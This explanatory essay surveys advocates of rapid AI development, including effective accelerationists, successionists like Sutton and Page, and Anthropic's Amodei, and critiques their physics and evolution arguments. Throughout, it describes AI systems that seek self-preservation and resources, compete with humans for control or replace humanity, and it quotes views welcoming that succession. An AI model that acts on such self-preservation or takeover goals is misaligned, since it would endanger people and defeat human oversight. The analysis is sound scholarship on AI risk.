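# How advocates of rapid AI development position themselves on alignment and human survival

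## Who argues for rapid AI development, and the two questions that divide them

Advocates of rapid AI development want companies to build, improve and release AI with as little deliberate delay as possible. They include venture capitalists, politicians, some eminent computer scientists and a movement that grew up on social media. The heads of a few leading AI companies count as advocates only with reservations. The advocates' main opponents are safety-focused critics, who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and therefore want to slow its development, attach conditions to it or regulate it.

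Many advocates of rapid AI development don't believe it will lead to catastrophe. Some think the danger is real and build AI anyway, and a few would accept human extinction if something better came afterward.

### The terms of the dispute

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The philosopher Émile Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, describes two ways it could outdo people. It might process information millions of times faster than a brain, or it might form concepts that human brains cannot, just as a dog cannot learn what a stock market is.

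Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals and respect the limits that its developers or users intend, and also the research on how to do this. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) gives a short argument for why it might be hard. The first claim, which philosophers call the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any final goal can go with almost any level of intelligence; the stock example is a brilliant machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. The second is that a capable system, whatever its final goal, has reason to keep itself running, gather resources and protect its goal from change, because each of these helps it succeed. If both claims hold, intelligence does not guarantee good conduct, and a superintelligence with the wrong goal would compete with people for control. Häggström grants that this framework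 is not as firmly established as a mathematical theorem.

*Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reports that scholars define an existential risk as one that could bring "Earth-originating intelligent life" to an early end or permanently destroy most of its potential. A future in which everybody survives can therefore still count as an existential catastrophe if people permanently lose the ability to shape what happens next. The definition also refers to intelligent life, not specifically to *Homo sapiens*.

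P(doom) is a person's estimated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Published estimates vary widely. Torres cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimates a roughly 1 in 10 chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a pioneer of AI safety, who estimates a more than 95% chance of annihilation. The two estimates are for different events, since Ord's includes catastrophes that leave people alive. A P(doom) is therefore hard to interpret without a definition of doom.

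### Two questions, and where each group stands

People who argue about the speed of AI development often mix up a question of value with a question of fact. The question of value is whether humanity, or something descended from it, should endure. The question of fact is whether fast AI development endangers it. Answering one doesn't settle the other. Someone who expects AI to end the species and finds that acceptable may want the same policy as someone who thinks the species must survive at any cost but sees no threat to it from AI.

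| Group | Representative | Should humanity, or something descended from it, endure? | Does fast AI development endanger it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective accelerationists | Guillaume Verdon | Conscious life should spread, whether human or machine | Hardly, and markets handle risk better than governments |
| Successionists | Richard Sutton | AI may be the heir; the human species need not last | Perhaps, but that is no decisive objection |
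| Techno-optimist investors | Marc Andreessen | Yes | No; overregulation is the threat |
| Researchers who doubt the danger | Yann LeCun | Yes | No |
| Companies that build in order to lead on safety | Dario Amodei | Yes | Yes |
| Politicians who race against China | JD Vance | Yes | Less than a rival's lead does |
| Supporters of d/acc | Vitalik Buterin | Yes | Yes, if dangerous technologies outrun defensive ones |

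The table groups people only roughly, and those within a group differ. Andreessen, a venture capitalist, is the easiest to place. Obsolete's *My Cover Story in Jacobin* puts him among those who agree with safety-focused critics that human-level AI is possible, but expect it to bring "an indefinite golden age of radical abundance" (the newsletter's words) and fear that regulators will stifle it. LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, takes a technical approach and has long dismissed talk of AI wiping people out.

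Some people who doubt that AI threatens human survival still don't advocate rapid development. Häggström quotes the AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker, who calls existential risk from AI "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". Critics of this kind mostly want attention for harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and invasions of privacy, and don't want to speed up development. Torres is also deeply sceptical of the doom scenarios and is among the industry's harshest opponents.

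Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, answers yes to both questions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, but that "building it too fast is reckless". Anthropic's solution was to compete at the frontier and make safety something that companies compete on, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". In the same essay, Amodei asks the whole industry to slow down, so he counts as an advocate of speed mainly because of what Anthropic did before the essay. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) remarks that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei called for the slowdown.

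Politicians who race against China see a rival's lead as the greatest danger. Vance, the US vice president, told an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that worrying about safety would not win the future of AI. Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, wants selective acceleration. His proposal, d/acc, is to push defensive and decentralising technologies ahead of dangerous ones.

The remaining two groups give unusual answers to the question of value. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement begun in 2022 that wants technology, above all AI, to advance as fast as possible and without central control. Verdon, a physicist and one of its founders, wants civilisation to climb "the Kardashev gradient", which means harnessing ever more energy. Its supporters generally consider the existential risk negligible. They aim for both human survival and the spread of consciousness through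 the universe, but these aims could diverge if machines turned out to be better than humans at spreading consciousness.

Successionists would hand the world over to AI as humanity's successor, even if that meant human extinction, according to Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who want AI to replace humanity*. Some people whom critics call successionists reject the label. Sutton, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, is the best-known researcher associated with these views. When asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, Sutton replied, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA." The reply appeared in a Wall Street Journal essay, which Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* excerpts. The headline of Landymore's article on the same essay, *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, goes further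 than Sutton's answer, which denies that the human species has a special claim to survive but doesn't express a hope that anyone dies.

Andreessen and Sutton can therefore support the same pace of development while disagreeing about nearly all their reasons for it. If strong evidence appeared that the next generation of AI would probably kill everyone, Andreessen would have a reason to change his position, while a strict successionist would first ask what the AI was going to be like.

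The two answers together do not determine a policy either. A safety-focused critic who believes that humanity should endure and that fast AI endangers it concludes that development should slow down. Anthropic held both beliefs for years and still built frontier models. They differed on whether one company's restraint would slow anyone else.

### What "extinction" can mean

The question of value is harder to answer than it looks, because the people who discuss it don't share a vocabulary. A philosophy paper on the subject, *‘Humanity’*, finds no clear agreement on what that word refers to in the extinction debate. At least three outcomes go by the name of extinction:

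- Nobody is left, and nothing takes our place. Humans go the way of the dodo.
- Replacement: separate AI minds take over, and *Homo sapiens* dies out.
- Transformation: humans change themselves, through genetic engineering, implants or copying their minds into computers, until no member of the old species remains.

Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, offers three terms for sorting these cases. "Terminal extinction" happens whenever *Homo sapiens* disappears for good, so it covers the whole list. "Final extinction" also requires that we leave no successors, which is true only of the dodo case. "Normative extinction" means that successors exist but lack something they ought to have. The usual example is consciousness. A machine civilisation might do science and write poetry without experiencing any of it. The paperclip machine that kills everyone brings about terminal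 and normative extinction, but not final extinction, because the machine is a successor.

Some philosophers define humanity broadly enough to include machines. Torres cites Nick Bostrom's definition of humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life, which, taken literally, would include an intelligent machine that killed us all. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, two philosophers who argue for giving great weight to the far future, count as human any descendants with moral status at least comparable to ours, biological or not. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, concludes that the sentence "I oppose human extinction" is meaningless until the speaker explains it.

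This is right as a warning about ambiguity, but weaker as evidence of what anyone wants. Someone can define humanity widely without welcoming every being the definition covers. And under the standard definition of existential risk, the paperclip future would still be a catastrophe, because it destroys the potential of intelligent life.

Torres draws a second distinction, which helps to explain why one person can welcome one outcome on the list and dread another. Going Extinct is the process, including any suffering and early death it involves. Being Extinct is the state afterwards, in which no more people ever live. Torres imagines a superintelligence that persuades everyone by honest argument to have no children, so that the species dies out over 120 years. People who think that only Going Extinct can be bad would have no objection. Torres calls this an equivalence view and holds it, with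 some qualifications. People who hold a further-loss view think that Being Extinct is bad in itself, so they would consider even this outcome a disaster. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to procreate "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Pro-extinctionists think that Being Extinct would be better than carrying on, though nearly all of them agree that killing people to bring it about would be bad.

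Someone who cares mainly about how the change happens may accept a slow, voluntary transformation but be horrified by a violent takeover. Someone who cares mainly about the future that results may be content with conscious, flourishing machines, but dread a planet of unconscious machines about as much as an empty one. A person attached to *Homo sapiens* itself has reason to resist every outcome on the list.

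The investor Peter Thiel's views show how hard these positions can be to separate in practice. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, recounts an interview in which Thiel hesitated at length over whether the human race should endure, answered yes, and then asked for technology that would let people change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. He was therefore endorsing the survival of something descended from humanity. Elon Musk's position is less clear. In October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main system. According to Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, many took this as a call for replacement. The metaphor does suggest that, but Musk did not mention in the post what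 would happen to the bootloader.

The importance of the distinction between replacing humanity and transforming it is disputed. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that talk of successionism spares advocates of transformation from criticism, since on Torres's account they too would see *Homo sapiens* give way, only to enhanced versions of themselves. Some of these advocates reply that old and new humans could live side by side. Torres rejects this "coexistence view", arguing that beings that powerful would have no reason to keep a useless species that uses up resources. This is a contestable prediction about how posthumans would behave. Torres concedes that Amodei, one of the examples, would probably never say publicly that the species should die out. Calling such people pro-extinctionists charges them with a consequence that they don't accept.

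Whether humans survive is also a separate question from whether they stay in control. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a large AI lab who expects a benevolent AI to rule over people permanently, and who finds this "still much better" than everyone dying, the outcome the employee fears most. Humanity would survive in that future, but it may still be a catastrophe under the definition of existential risk. Teslo reports that many people in San Francisco regard it as one of the better outcomes available.

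### A short timeline

- 1988: The roboticist Hans Moravec publishes *Mind Children*, which foresees thinking machines displacing biological humans.
- 1990s: Nick Land and the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a philosophy collective at the University of Warwick, theorise that capitalism will accelerate until AI surpasses and eliminates humanity.
- 2010: The critic Benjamin Noys popularises the word "accelerationism".
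- 2015: Google's co-founder Larry Page accuses Musk of "speciesism".
- May 2022: Four pseudonymous authors publish the newsletter that contains the earliest known reference to e/acc.
- Spring 2023: An open letter calls for a pause in giant AI experiments. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind sign a statement that ranks extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.
- Autumn 2023: Andreessen publishes the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", and Buterin proposes d/acc. In December, Forbes identifies Verdon as the person behind e/acc's leading pseudonym, Beff Jezos.
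- November 2024: Donald Trump wins the US presidency, and several technology executives and investors welcome the prospect of deregulation.
- September 2026: Amodei calls for a slower pace at the frontier. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk both respond favourably, as Karpf notes.

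## Effective accelerationism and its argument from physics and evolution

Most advocates of rapid AI development argue from its benefits, the danger of rivals or doubts about the risk. Effective accelerationists also claim that the laws of physics support their position. They believe that the universe tends towards greater intelligence and greater use of energy, and that people should promote this tendency whether or not the intelligence remains human.

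The fullest statement of this is *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which Verdon published in July 2022 under the name Beff Jezos and wrote with a co-founder known only as Bayeslord. It is a list of quick bullet points, but they do form an argument:

1. Matter with energy flowing through it rearranges itself to capture more free energy (energy that can do useful work) and turn it into entropy, roughly disorder or waste heat. The physicist Jeremy England calls this dissipative adaptation. The universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter has become better at it.
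2. Life began this way. Living things replicate because more copies burn through free energy faster, so evolution is a special case of the same principle.
3. Intelligence is the same adaptation on a shorter timescale. It lets organisms spot patterns that lead to resources, and past a certain scale it becomes conscious.
4. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources. Capitalism moves resources to the useful ones, which makes it a form of intelligence too.
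5. Nobody understands this system well enough to steer it from above, and attempts to do so suppress the variety that it needs in order to adapt.
6. People should therefore follow the "will of the universe" and speed the process towards its limit, the "technocapital singularity".

This argument does not guarantee that humans will survive. The movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", and Verdon expects consciousness to move into other materials in order to reach the stars. He and Bayeslord liken attachment to the human form to the old belief that everything revolves around the Earth. They dismiss the common fear that the machines in such a future might be clever but have no inner life. There is "no need to worry about creating 'zombie' forms of higher intelligence", they write, because conscious forms will outcompete them.

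If all of this were true, there would be little need for alignment research, because selection would already favour minds worth having and tying AI to human goals would only slow it down.

### What the physics proves

The notes trace dissipative adaptation back to a result that the physicist Gavin Crooks published in 1999, in *Entropy production fluctuation theorem and the nonequilibrium work relation*. It compares a process with the same process run backwards. Take a small system in contact with a heat bath, meaning surroundings so large that their temperature stays fixed. In the form that Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, use, the relation is:

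P(reversed path) / P(path) = e^(−βΔQ)

A path is one exact sequence of microscopic arrangements, and P(path) is the probability that the system follows it from a given start. P(reversed path) is the probability of the same sequence in reverse, with every velocity flipped and any outside force also run backwards. ΔQ is the heat the system releases into the bath along the path, and β is 1 divided by the temperature, measured in units of energy. If βΔQ is 10, the reversed path is about 22,000 times less likely than the original. This relation is well established, and experimenters confirmed it by pulling single RNA molecules open with optical tweezers and letting them refold, as *Verification of the Crooks fluctuation theorem* describes.

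England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, extended the idea from exact paths to events that a biologist would recognise, such as one bacterium becoming two:

β⟨ΔQ⟩ + ΔS + ln P(II→I) ≥ 0

Here I is the starting condition (one bacterium in broth) and II the later one (two bacteria). ⟨ΔQ⟩ is the average heat released. ΔS is the change in the system's internal entropy, which grows with the number of microscopic arrangements open to the system. P(II→I) is the probability that the system goes back in the same amount of time, for instance because one bacterium falls apart into the food it came from. The logarithm of a tiny probability is a large negative number that the other two terms must offset, so a change that is harder to undo must produce more entropy.

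England applied this to *E. coli*, using a division time of 20 minutes and a lifetime of about 600 years for the chemical bonds that hold its proteins together. He found that the bacterium releases less than three times the minimum heat. For a self-copying RNA molecule that doubles every hour, the minimum was 7 kilocalories per mole, and the reaction supplies about 10. DNA is far more durable, so a DNA molecule copying itself at the same speed in the same way would need 16, which is more than the reaction can provide.

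So the inequality sets a minimum amount of heat that a replicator must release, but it does not imply that nature prefers whatever releases the most. In the DNA case, physics rules out the replicator that would have to release more heat. England describes the result as "simply a precise statement of the Second Law of Thermodynamics".

Even the link between entropy production and growth is disputed. Physicists usually read England's result as a rule that ties the entropy produced in copying to the ratio of a replicator's growth rate to its decay rate. Kolchinsky (2024) argues in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* that no such rule can exist. If each replicator had a fixed chance of copying itself and a fixed chance of turning back into its exact ingredients, the minimum entropy per copy would rise without limit as the population grew. Real replicators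 mostly decay into waste products, which is a separate process from copying, so physics sets no general relationship between the two.

The 2014 paper comes closest to what e/acc needs, because it compares two possible futures and not one future with its own reversal. For a system that starts in condition I and could end up in II or III, Perunov and colleagues arrive, after some simplifying assumptions, at:

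ln [P(I→II) / P(I→III)] = Δ ln Ω + Δ ln R + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

Each Δ is the value for II minus the value for III. Ω is the number of microscopic arrangements that belong to an outcome, so disordered outcomes have an advantage. R is the probability of returning to the start by the same routes, which is high when there are few barriers. Ψ is the average heat released along the way, divided by the temperature. Φ is a correction that grows when the heat released varies a lot between routes.

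This does contain the exponential that Verdon likes to cite. If two outcomes are otherwise equal, the one whose formation releases more heat is exponentially more likely. The paper illustrates this with a particle between two identical places. Without an outside force, the particle is as likely to hop left as right. When a force repeatedly raises and lowers the left-hand place and its barrier, the particle becomes more likely to hop left, releasing heat as it does. With a barrier ten times the thermal energy, the leftward rate at its peak is about 150 times the rightward rate.

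But other things are rarely equal, and Perunov and colleagues write that maximising average heat alone "is not predicted to correspond to a likely outcome". A system can also release plenty of heat by cycling through the same states. Their paper calls a clump of matter "adapted" merely if it is well tuned to whatever is pushing it, as a swing is to well-timed shoves. The argument does not use replication or natural selection, and its equation has no term for intelligence. England wrote in 2015 that dissipative adaptation "should seem like too simple an idea to be true", a passage quoted by a commenter on *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*.

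The post under which that comment appears is the most careful physics-based critique of e/acc. Its author finds no error in England's derivation but objects to Verdon applying it to the universe as a whole. The theory covers systems that receive useful energy from outside, as the Earth does from the Sun. As far as anyone knows, the universe receives no such energy.

Even on Earth, life adds less entropy than one might think, because sunlight becomes heat whether it falls on a tree or on bare soil. This holds even though, as Verdon argued in an interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Guillaume Verdon*, people are far better at producing heat than a rock of the same mass. Elsewhere, life adds hardly any entropy. If the universe had a will to increase entropy, black holes would fulfill it better than life does. They hold vastly more entropy than all the stars, and *The predictive power of dissipative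 adaptation* includes a calculation in which throwing nutrients into a black hole creates more entropy than any number of generations of bacteria could by eating them.

### Fisher's theorem and the value of variety

Effective accelerationists draw on biology to argue against top-down control. In 1930 Ronald Fisher, a founder of population genetics, proved the fundamental theorem of natural selection. In its simplest form, the theorem is that natural selection raises a population's average fitness at a rate set by the heritable variance in fitness. Fitness here means the number of surviving copies an organism leaves.

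Suppose a slow type of bacterium leaves 1 copy per generation, a fast type leaves 3, and the population starts with equal numbers of each.

| Generation | Share of fast type | Average fitness | Variance in fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 75% | 2.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 90% | 2.80 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 96% | 2.93 | 0.14 |

In each generation, average fitness rises by the variance divided by the current average. The first increase is 1.00/2.00 = 0.5, and the second is 0.75/2.50 = 0.3. More variance means faster improvement, as stated in the notes.

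Only heritable variance in fitness raises the average, though. If the bacteria that left 3 copies were just lucky, the variance in the first generation would be the same, but their offspring would do no better than the others and the average would stay at 2. Variety that doesn't affect fitness doesn't raise the average either. The average also can't pass 3, the fitness of the best type already present, unless a better mutant appears, and the theorem doesn't explain how one might arise.

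A market with many kinds of firm has variety in the everyday sense, but Fisher's theorem would apply only if firms produced copies of themselves that inherited whatever made the originals multiply. Some business practices do spread a little like that, but nobody has shown that the theorem describes an economy, let alone that a particular safety rule would slow the economy down. There is a good case for letting many people try many things, because nobody knows in advance what will work, but that is an old argument from economics and doesn't depend on Fisher's theorem.

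The argument also has a limit, which came up in July 2026 when Verdon appeared on the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, Manifold, in the episode *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*. Hsu, who mostly agreed with Verdon, suggested that safety-focused critics would happily accept variety if somebody reduced the risk of it going very badly for humans. Verdon replied that this isn't possible, because breakthroughs come from the extreme outcomes. But a rule can sometimes make extremely bad outcomes less likely without much effect on extremely good ones. Evolution also continues after a fatal mutation, because the rest of the population survives when the animal carrying it dies. If an experiment with AI kills everyone, nobody is left to learn from it.

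### From what is likely to what is good

Even if physics did favour ever larger and cleverer civilisations, it wouldn't follow that anyone ought to help bring them about. Philosophers since David Hume have pointed out that a description of how things are does not by itself establish what anyone should do. A reader commenting on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that her nutrients should return to the soil. The doctor may be right about the nitrogen cycle, but that doesn't justify withholding treatment.

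*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* adds that nature also produced a great deal of infant death, which people decided not to accept. It is also odd to urge people to obey a law of nature, since they can't choose whether to obey one such as gravity. If humanity can choose to slow AI development, then any natural tendency toward speed can't be very strong.

One of several replies from defenders of e/acc is that the movement never told people to let nature take its course. They say life is worth expanding, so a virus that wiped out humanity would be bad because humans have the best chance of carrying life to other planets. This handles the cancer doctor example fairly well, but it adds the value judgement that more life is better, which has to be defended like any other. It also makes human survival valuable only as a means to spreading life.

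Another reply is that entropy is a sign of progress and not the goal, since a growing civilisation gives off more waste heat as a by-product. Verdon told Manifold that capturing free energy is a "much better metric for the progress of civilization" than pleasure and pain, which he regards as noisy signals of whether an organism will persist. This answers the objection about black holes, since a black hole doesn't put free energy to any use.

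The argument leaves open what the goal is. In the same interview Verdon speaks of maximising free energy capture and how long civilisation persists, and of having more intelligence, which he calls "the ultimate good". These goals can conflict. The free energy within reach is finite, so a frugal civilisation might outlast one that grows as fast as it can. Verdon also says he would rather die than see a world government control people through a single AI. Many people would agree, but that is a judgement about freedom and doesn't follow from the equations.

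The best version of the argument appeals to people's desire for survival and doesn't require the universe to have a will. Verdon's slogan "accelerate or die" means that whoever refuses to use a powerful technology will lose ground to whoever uses it, so anyone who wants their family, country or ideas to last has a reason to accelerate. This version avoids the leap from "is" to "ought" because it starts from something people already want. But it depends on the factual claim that those who accelerate survive what they build. If an AI that has no use for its makers wins the race, they will die even though they accelerated. The likelihood of that outcome is the original dispute between advocates of acceleration and their safety-focused critics, and thermodynamics doesn't settle it.

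### What selection would keep

One of e/acc's stated aims is to spread "the light of consciousness", so critics who sometimes accuse it of not caring about consciousness are being unfair. It follows that a universe full of unconscious machines would be a failure by e/acc's own standards, and an instance of what Torres calls normative extinction. The only protection against this in Verdon and Bayeslord's notes is their assertion that zombies, or beings without consciousness, would be at a "thermodynamic/evolutionary disadvantage".

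The assertion has some merit. Human consciousness evolved, so perhaps it is useful, for instance by letting an animal keep track of its own thinking. Yet selection keeps traits that help an organism reproduce and removes those that hinder it on balance. Bacteria have thrived for billions of years without, as far as anyone can tell, any inner life. Engineers may also find ways to perform the useful functions of consciousness without the experience. No experiment has settled the matter, so the assertion is a weak reason for a policy of not worrying. Even if consciousness did win out, the conscious minds might not be happy, kind or interested in people.

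The pseudonymous writer roon, of OpenAI, raised a related objection in July 2026, that one replicating pattern could take nearly everything. Fisher's theorem gives this worry some support. In the table above, selection raises average fitness by eliminating the variety it depends on, and after three generations one type makes up 96% of the population. An advocate who values variety and trusts competition to preserve it has to explain why competition among AIs wouldn't end the same way. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* treats this as a safety problem, because the best possible replicator might be a mindless maker of paperclips.

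A takeover by one pattern isn't inevitable. Blue whales and phytoplankton share an ocean and depend on each other, as Perunov and colleagues remark, and it makes no sense to ask which is fitter. Variety persists where there are many ways to survive and no organism is good at all of them. But a general intelligence that can copy itself and learn any skill might be good at all of them. Verdon seems to recognize this risk. He told Manifold that the greatest danger is a large gap in AI power between one party and the rest, and he wants open-source AI to spread capabilities widely. That may be good policy, but in proposing it he concedes that people have to work for a balance of power that physics doesn't guarantee.

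E/acc's theory gives no reason to expect that humans would survive selection. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks also starts from natural selection among AIs and concludes that it threatens people.

### Nick Land's version

The idea that capitalism is a kind of intelligence is older than e/acc, and a footnote in the notes credits it to Nick Land. In 1990s essays such as "Machinic Desire" and "Meltdown", Land described capital as an inhuman intelligence assembling itself out of human labour, desire and machinery. In his account, markets use people until they are no longer needed, though people think they are using markets to get what they want. He predicted in "Meltdown" that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future".

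Verdon told Manifold that he is "Landian" in the sense that he thinks capitalism is literally equivalent to an AI algorithm. In his 2023 manifesto, Andreessen also borrows Land's phrase "techno-capital machine". Both men are far more optimistic than Land and expect the machine to make people richer, though his theory gave them no reason to think so.

In a 2013 blog post, "Against Orthogonality", Land also rejects the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly intelligent machine could care only about paperclips. Häggström treats self-protection and gathering resources as means to a system's final goal, but Land argues that such drives are the only real purposes. In his view, evolution did not give animals goals from outside, and what they value for its own sake began as something useful for survival. He concludes that a mind that makes its own intelligence the goal will outcompete one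 that is stuck with making paperclips or promoting human welfare. If he is right, alignment puts a system at a disadvantage, and competition will eliminate aligned systems.

Land's argument is better than its reputation suggests, but it doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis, because it concerns which minds would win a long competition rather than which minds are possible. A paperclip maker can pursue intelligence just as hard as Land's ideal mind for as long as that helps it make more paperclips later. An early winner might also end the competition before selection had time to improve any mind's goals. Even if Land is right about everything, humans would be about as badly off as if the orthogonality thesis were true, because a mind that cares only about becoming more intelligent has no reason to leave people the land, energy and raw materials they live on.

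### Verdon on humanity's fate

Verdon has spoken more favorably about human survival since 2022. In the notes he called himself a post-humanist, and critics took this to mean that he would accept human extinction. In December 2023 Yudkowsky said that he and Verdon seemed to agree about what different actions would cause and to disagree only about whether the outcome would be terrible. Defenders considered this a smear, pointing out that Verdon didn't expect AI to kill everyone and that he thought a world with less consciousness would be worse.

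Verdon emphasised optimism when he spoke on the Lex Fridman Podcast soon after Forbes revealed his name. He said that the laws of physics make a better and grander future statistically likely, and that believing in such a future helps bring it about.

Verdon gave his most detailed account in the Manifold interview of July 2026. Hsu asked what he would say to somebody who wants humans to stay at the centre of civilisation and doesn't care what wonderful thing might replace them. Verdon described several paths. People can remain as they are, in which case they "progressively become low fitness and die out". They can change their biology quickly, perhaps with AI to guide the genetic engineering, or they can merge with machines. He also predicted purely synthetic minds with no tie to humans. He expects all of this to happen and says he is at peace with it.

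He has also expressed views that are not in the notes. He wants to "engineer a symbiotic outcome" in which neither humans nor AIs live as parasites on the other. He says that building machines that capture more energy "doesn't mean we have to leave our brains behind". He thinks biology is underexplored, since a human brain runs on 20 watts and engineers could adapt a branch of humanity to life on Mars. He wants to align machines with human will, but also to align human culture with the persistence of machines.

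His confidence rests partly on his view that today's models have little or no interest in preserving themselves, because they start up, read some notes, do a bit of work and shut down. If that changes, he thinks people who threaten to unplug machines and bomb data centres could provoke the war they fear. But Häggström's argument requires only that an AI has a goal it can't achieve once it is switched off, not that it fears death as an animal does.

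Verdon's hope for symbiosis is new in emphasis and commits him to more than the notes did, but his standard of value is much the same. He still thinks what matters is that lifelike matter persists and grows, and he gives humans no special claim. He asks people not to cause "unnecessary suffering" along the way, but says in the same conversation that suffering isn't objective from the standpoint of physics. So it's hard to see what in his framework would protect humans if symbiosis were the less efficient arrangement.

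Verdon replies to those who simply want the human species to continue that evolution would keep changing it even if every machine were shut down. That is true, but he conflates evolutionary change with replacement by machines, which is very different. Genetic drift takes many thousands of years, and in every generation parents raise children much like themselves. Machines could replace humans within a single lifetime, without people having a say in it.

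## The argument that AI should succeed humanity

Successionists claim that AI will replace humanity whatever anyone does, and that this would be good. People often conflate these two claims, but each needs its own support, because something unavoidable can still be bad. The AI lab employee who spoke to Teslo, for example, called permanent rule by AI "not my preferred outcome" but thought that nobody could now stop superintelligence or what would follow from it.

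### Mind children and artilects

The roboticist Hans Moravec made both claims in *Mind Children* (1988). He borrowed an idea from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who suggested that life on Earth began as clay crystals. In his hypothesis, carbon molecules began as the crystals' tools, then became better at heredity than the clay and replaced it. Moravec thought that humans were now in the clay's position, because they pass on much of what they value through culture, and machines would soon be able to store and improve that culture without human help.

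This did not trouble Moravec. In a later book, *Robot* (1999), he called the machines "ourselves in more potent form" and advised people to "bow out when we can no longer contribute". He expected people to have a comfortable retirement first, with taxes on automated companies funding pensions that started earlier and earlier in life. *Mind Children* also describes how people could join the machines instead of being replaced by them. In its example, a robot surgeon copies a patient's brain into a computer layer by layer while the patient stays awake.

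Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who spent years trying to build artificial brains, predicted in *The Artilect War* (2005) that humanity would split over whether to build artilects, which are artificial intellects far above the human level. Cosmists would want to build them, and Terrans would go to war to prevent it. He thought the war could kill billions of people this century. De Garis sided with the Cosmists because he thought creating godlike minds was the grandest thing humans could do, though he couldn't promise that artilects would be kind to people.

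Later successionists say less about who might resist. Torres took up the question again in October 2026 and argued that people who look forward to AI rule have hardly considered how the transition would go when nearly everyone else objects.

### Page, Musk and the charge of speciesism

The best-known dispute over succession took place at a party in California's Napa Valley, where Google's co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "speciesist". According to the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017), Page said that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that if people let digital minds run free, the outcome would almost certainly be good. Musk kept asking how Page could be so sure that those minds wouldn't destroy everything people care about.

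Other accounts differ. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk dates the quarrel to 2013 and says Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed humans, even in consciousness. The New York Times dates it to Musk's birthday party in 2015 and says Page expected several kinds of intelligence to compete for resources until the best one won. Musk told the story again in an interview with Tablet magazine in December 2026. According to Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), an abridged Chinese translation, Musk told Page that the future must contain humans and not just machine consciousness. When Page called him a speciesist for this, Musk asked whose side Page was on. Musk calls the insult the last straw before he decided to start OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. The 2015 date fits this story better, since OpenAI opened in December of that year.

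The accounts, none of which comes from Page, also disagree about what he believed. Tegmark describes him as optimistic about how free digital minds would behave, while in Musk's account he doesn't seem to care whether people survive.

The word "speciesism" comes from animal ethics, where the philosopher Peter Singer popularised it in the 1970s. It means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. If pain is bad because of how it feels, it is as bad in a pig as in a person, and the same would hold for a machine that could feel. This is a good argument for caring about conscious machines but a poor one for replacing people with them, because the interests of the billions of people now alive would still count, and most of them want to go on living.

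Wanting one's own kind to continue also doesn't imply contempt for others. The last speakers of a language may want their grandchildren to learn it without thinking other languages inferior. Page's charge would work against someone who thought machine minds couldn't matter, but by every account Musk was asking that humans continue to exist too.

### Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable

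Richard Sutton helped to found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. He gave a four-part argument for succession in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant point of view, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
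3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that power will pass either to AI or to AI-augmented humans, so his "succession" could mean that humans are transformed or that they are replaced. He gives no date for this, and his argument doesn't depend on today's large language models, which he considers a dead end because they imitate what people say and don't learn from the consequences of their own actions.

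Humanity has no unified viewpoint, but it can stop a technology without one. Governments that agreed on little else phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Sutton could reply that a ban on superintelligence would have to hold forever. If a ban had a 5% chance of collapsing in any given decade, it would probably fail within 140 years and would have only about an 8% chance of lasting 500. This makes succession look likely in the very long run. But even such a ban could postpone succession beyond the lifetime of everyone now alive, so succession is far from inevitable in any sense that matters to current policy.

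The prediction that researchers will come to understand intelligence is plausible, since brains are physical systems. The argument may not depend on it, because engineers can train a system that works without knowing how it works. Sutton's claim that succession is good relies more on that understanding. He welcomes a shift from beings that copy themselves without knowing how their minds work to beings that understand intelligence and can redesign it. If superintelligence arrives before the understanding does, as Patel fears when he speaks of "entities we don't fully understand", Sutton loses one of his reasons for welcoming succession.

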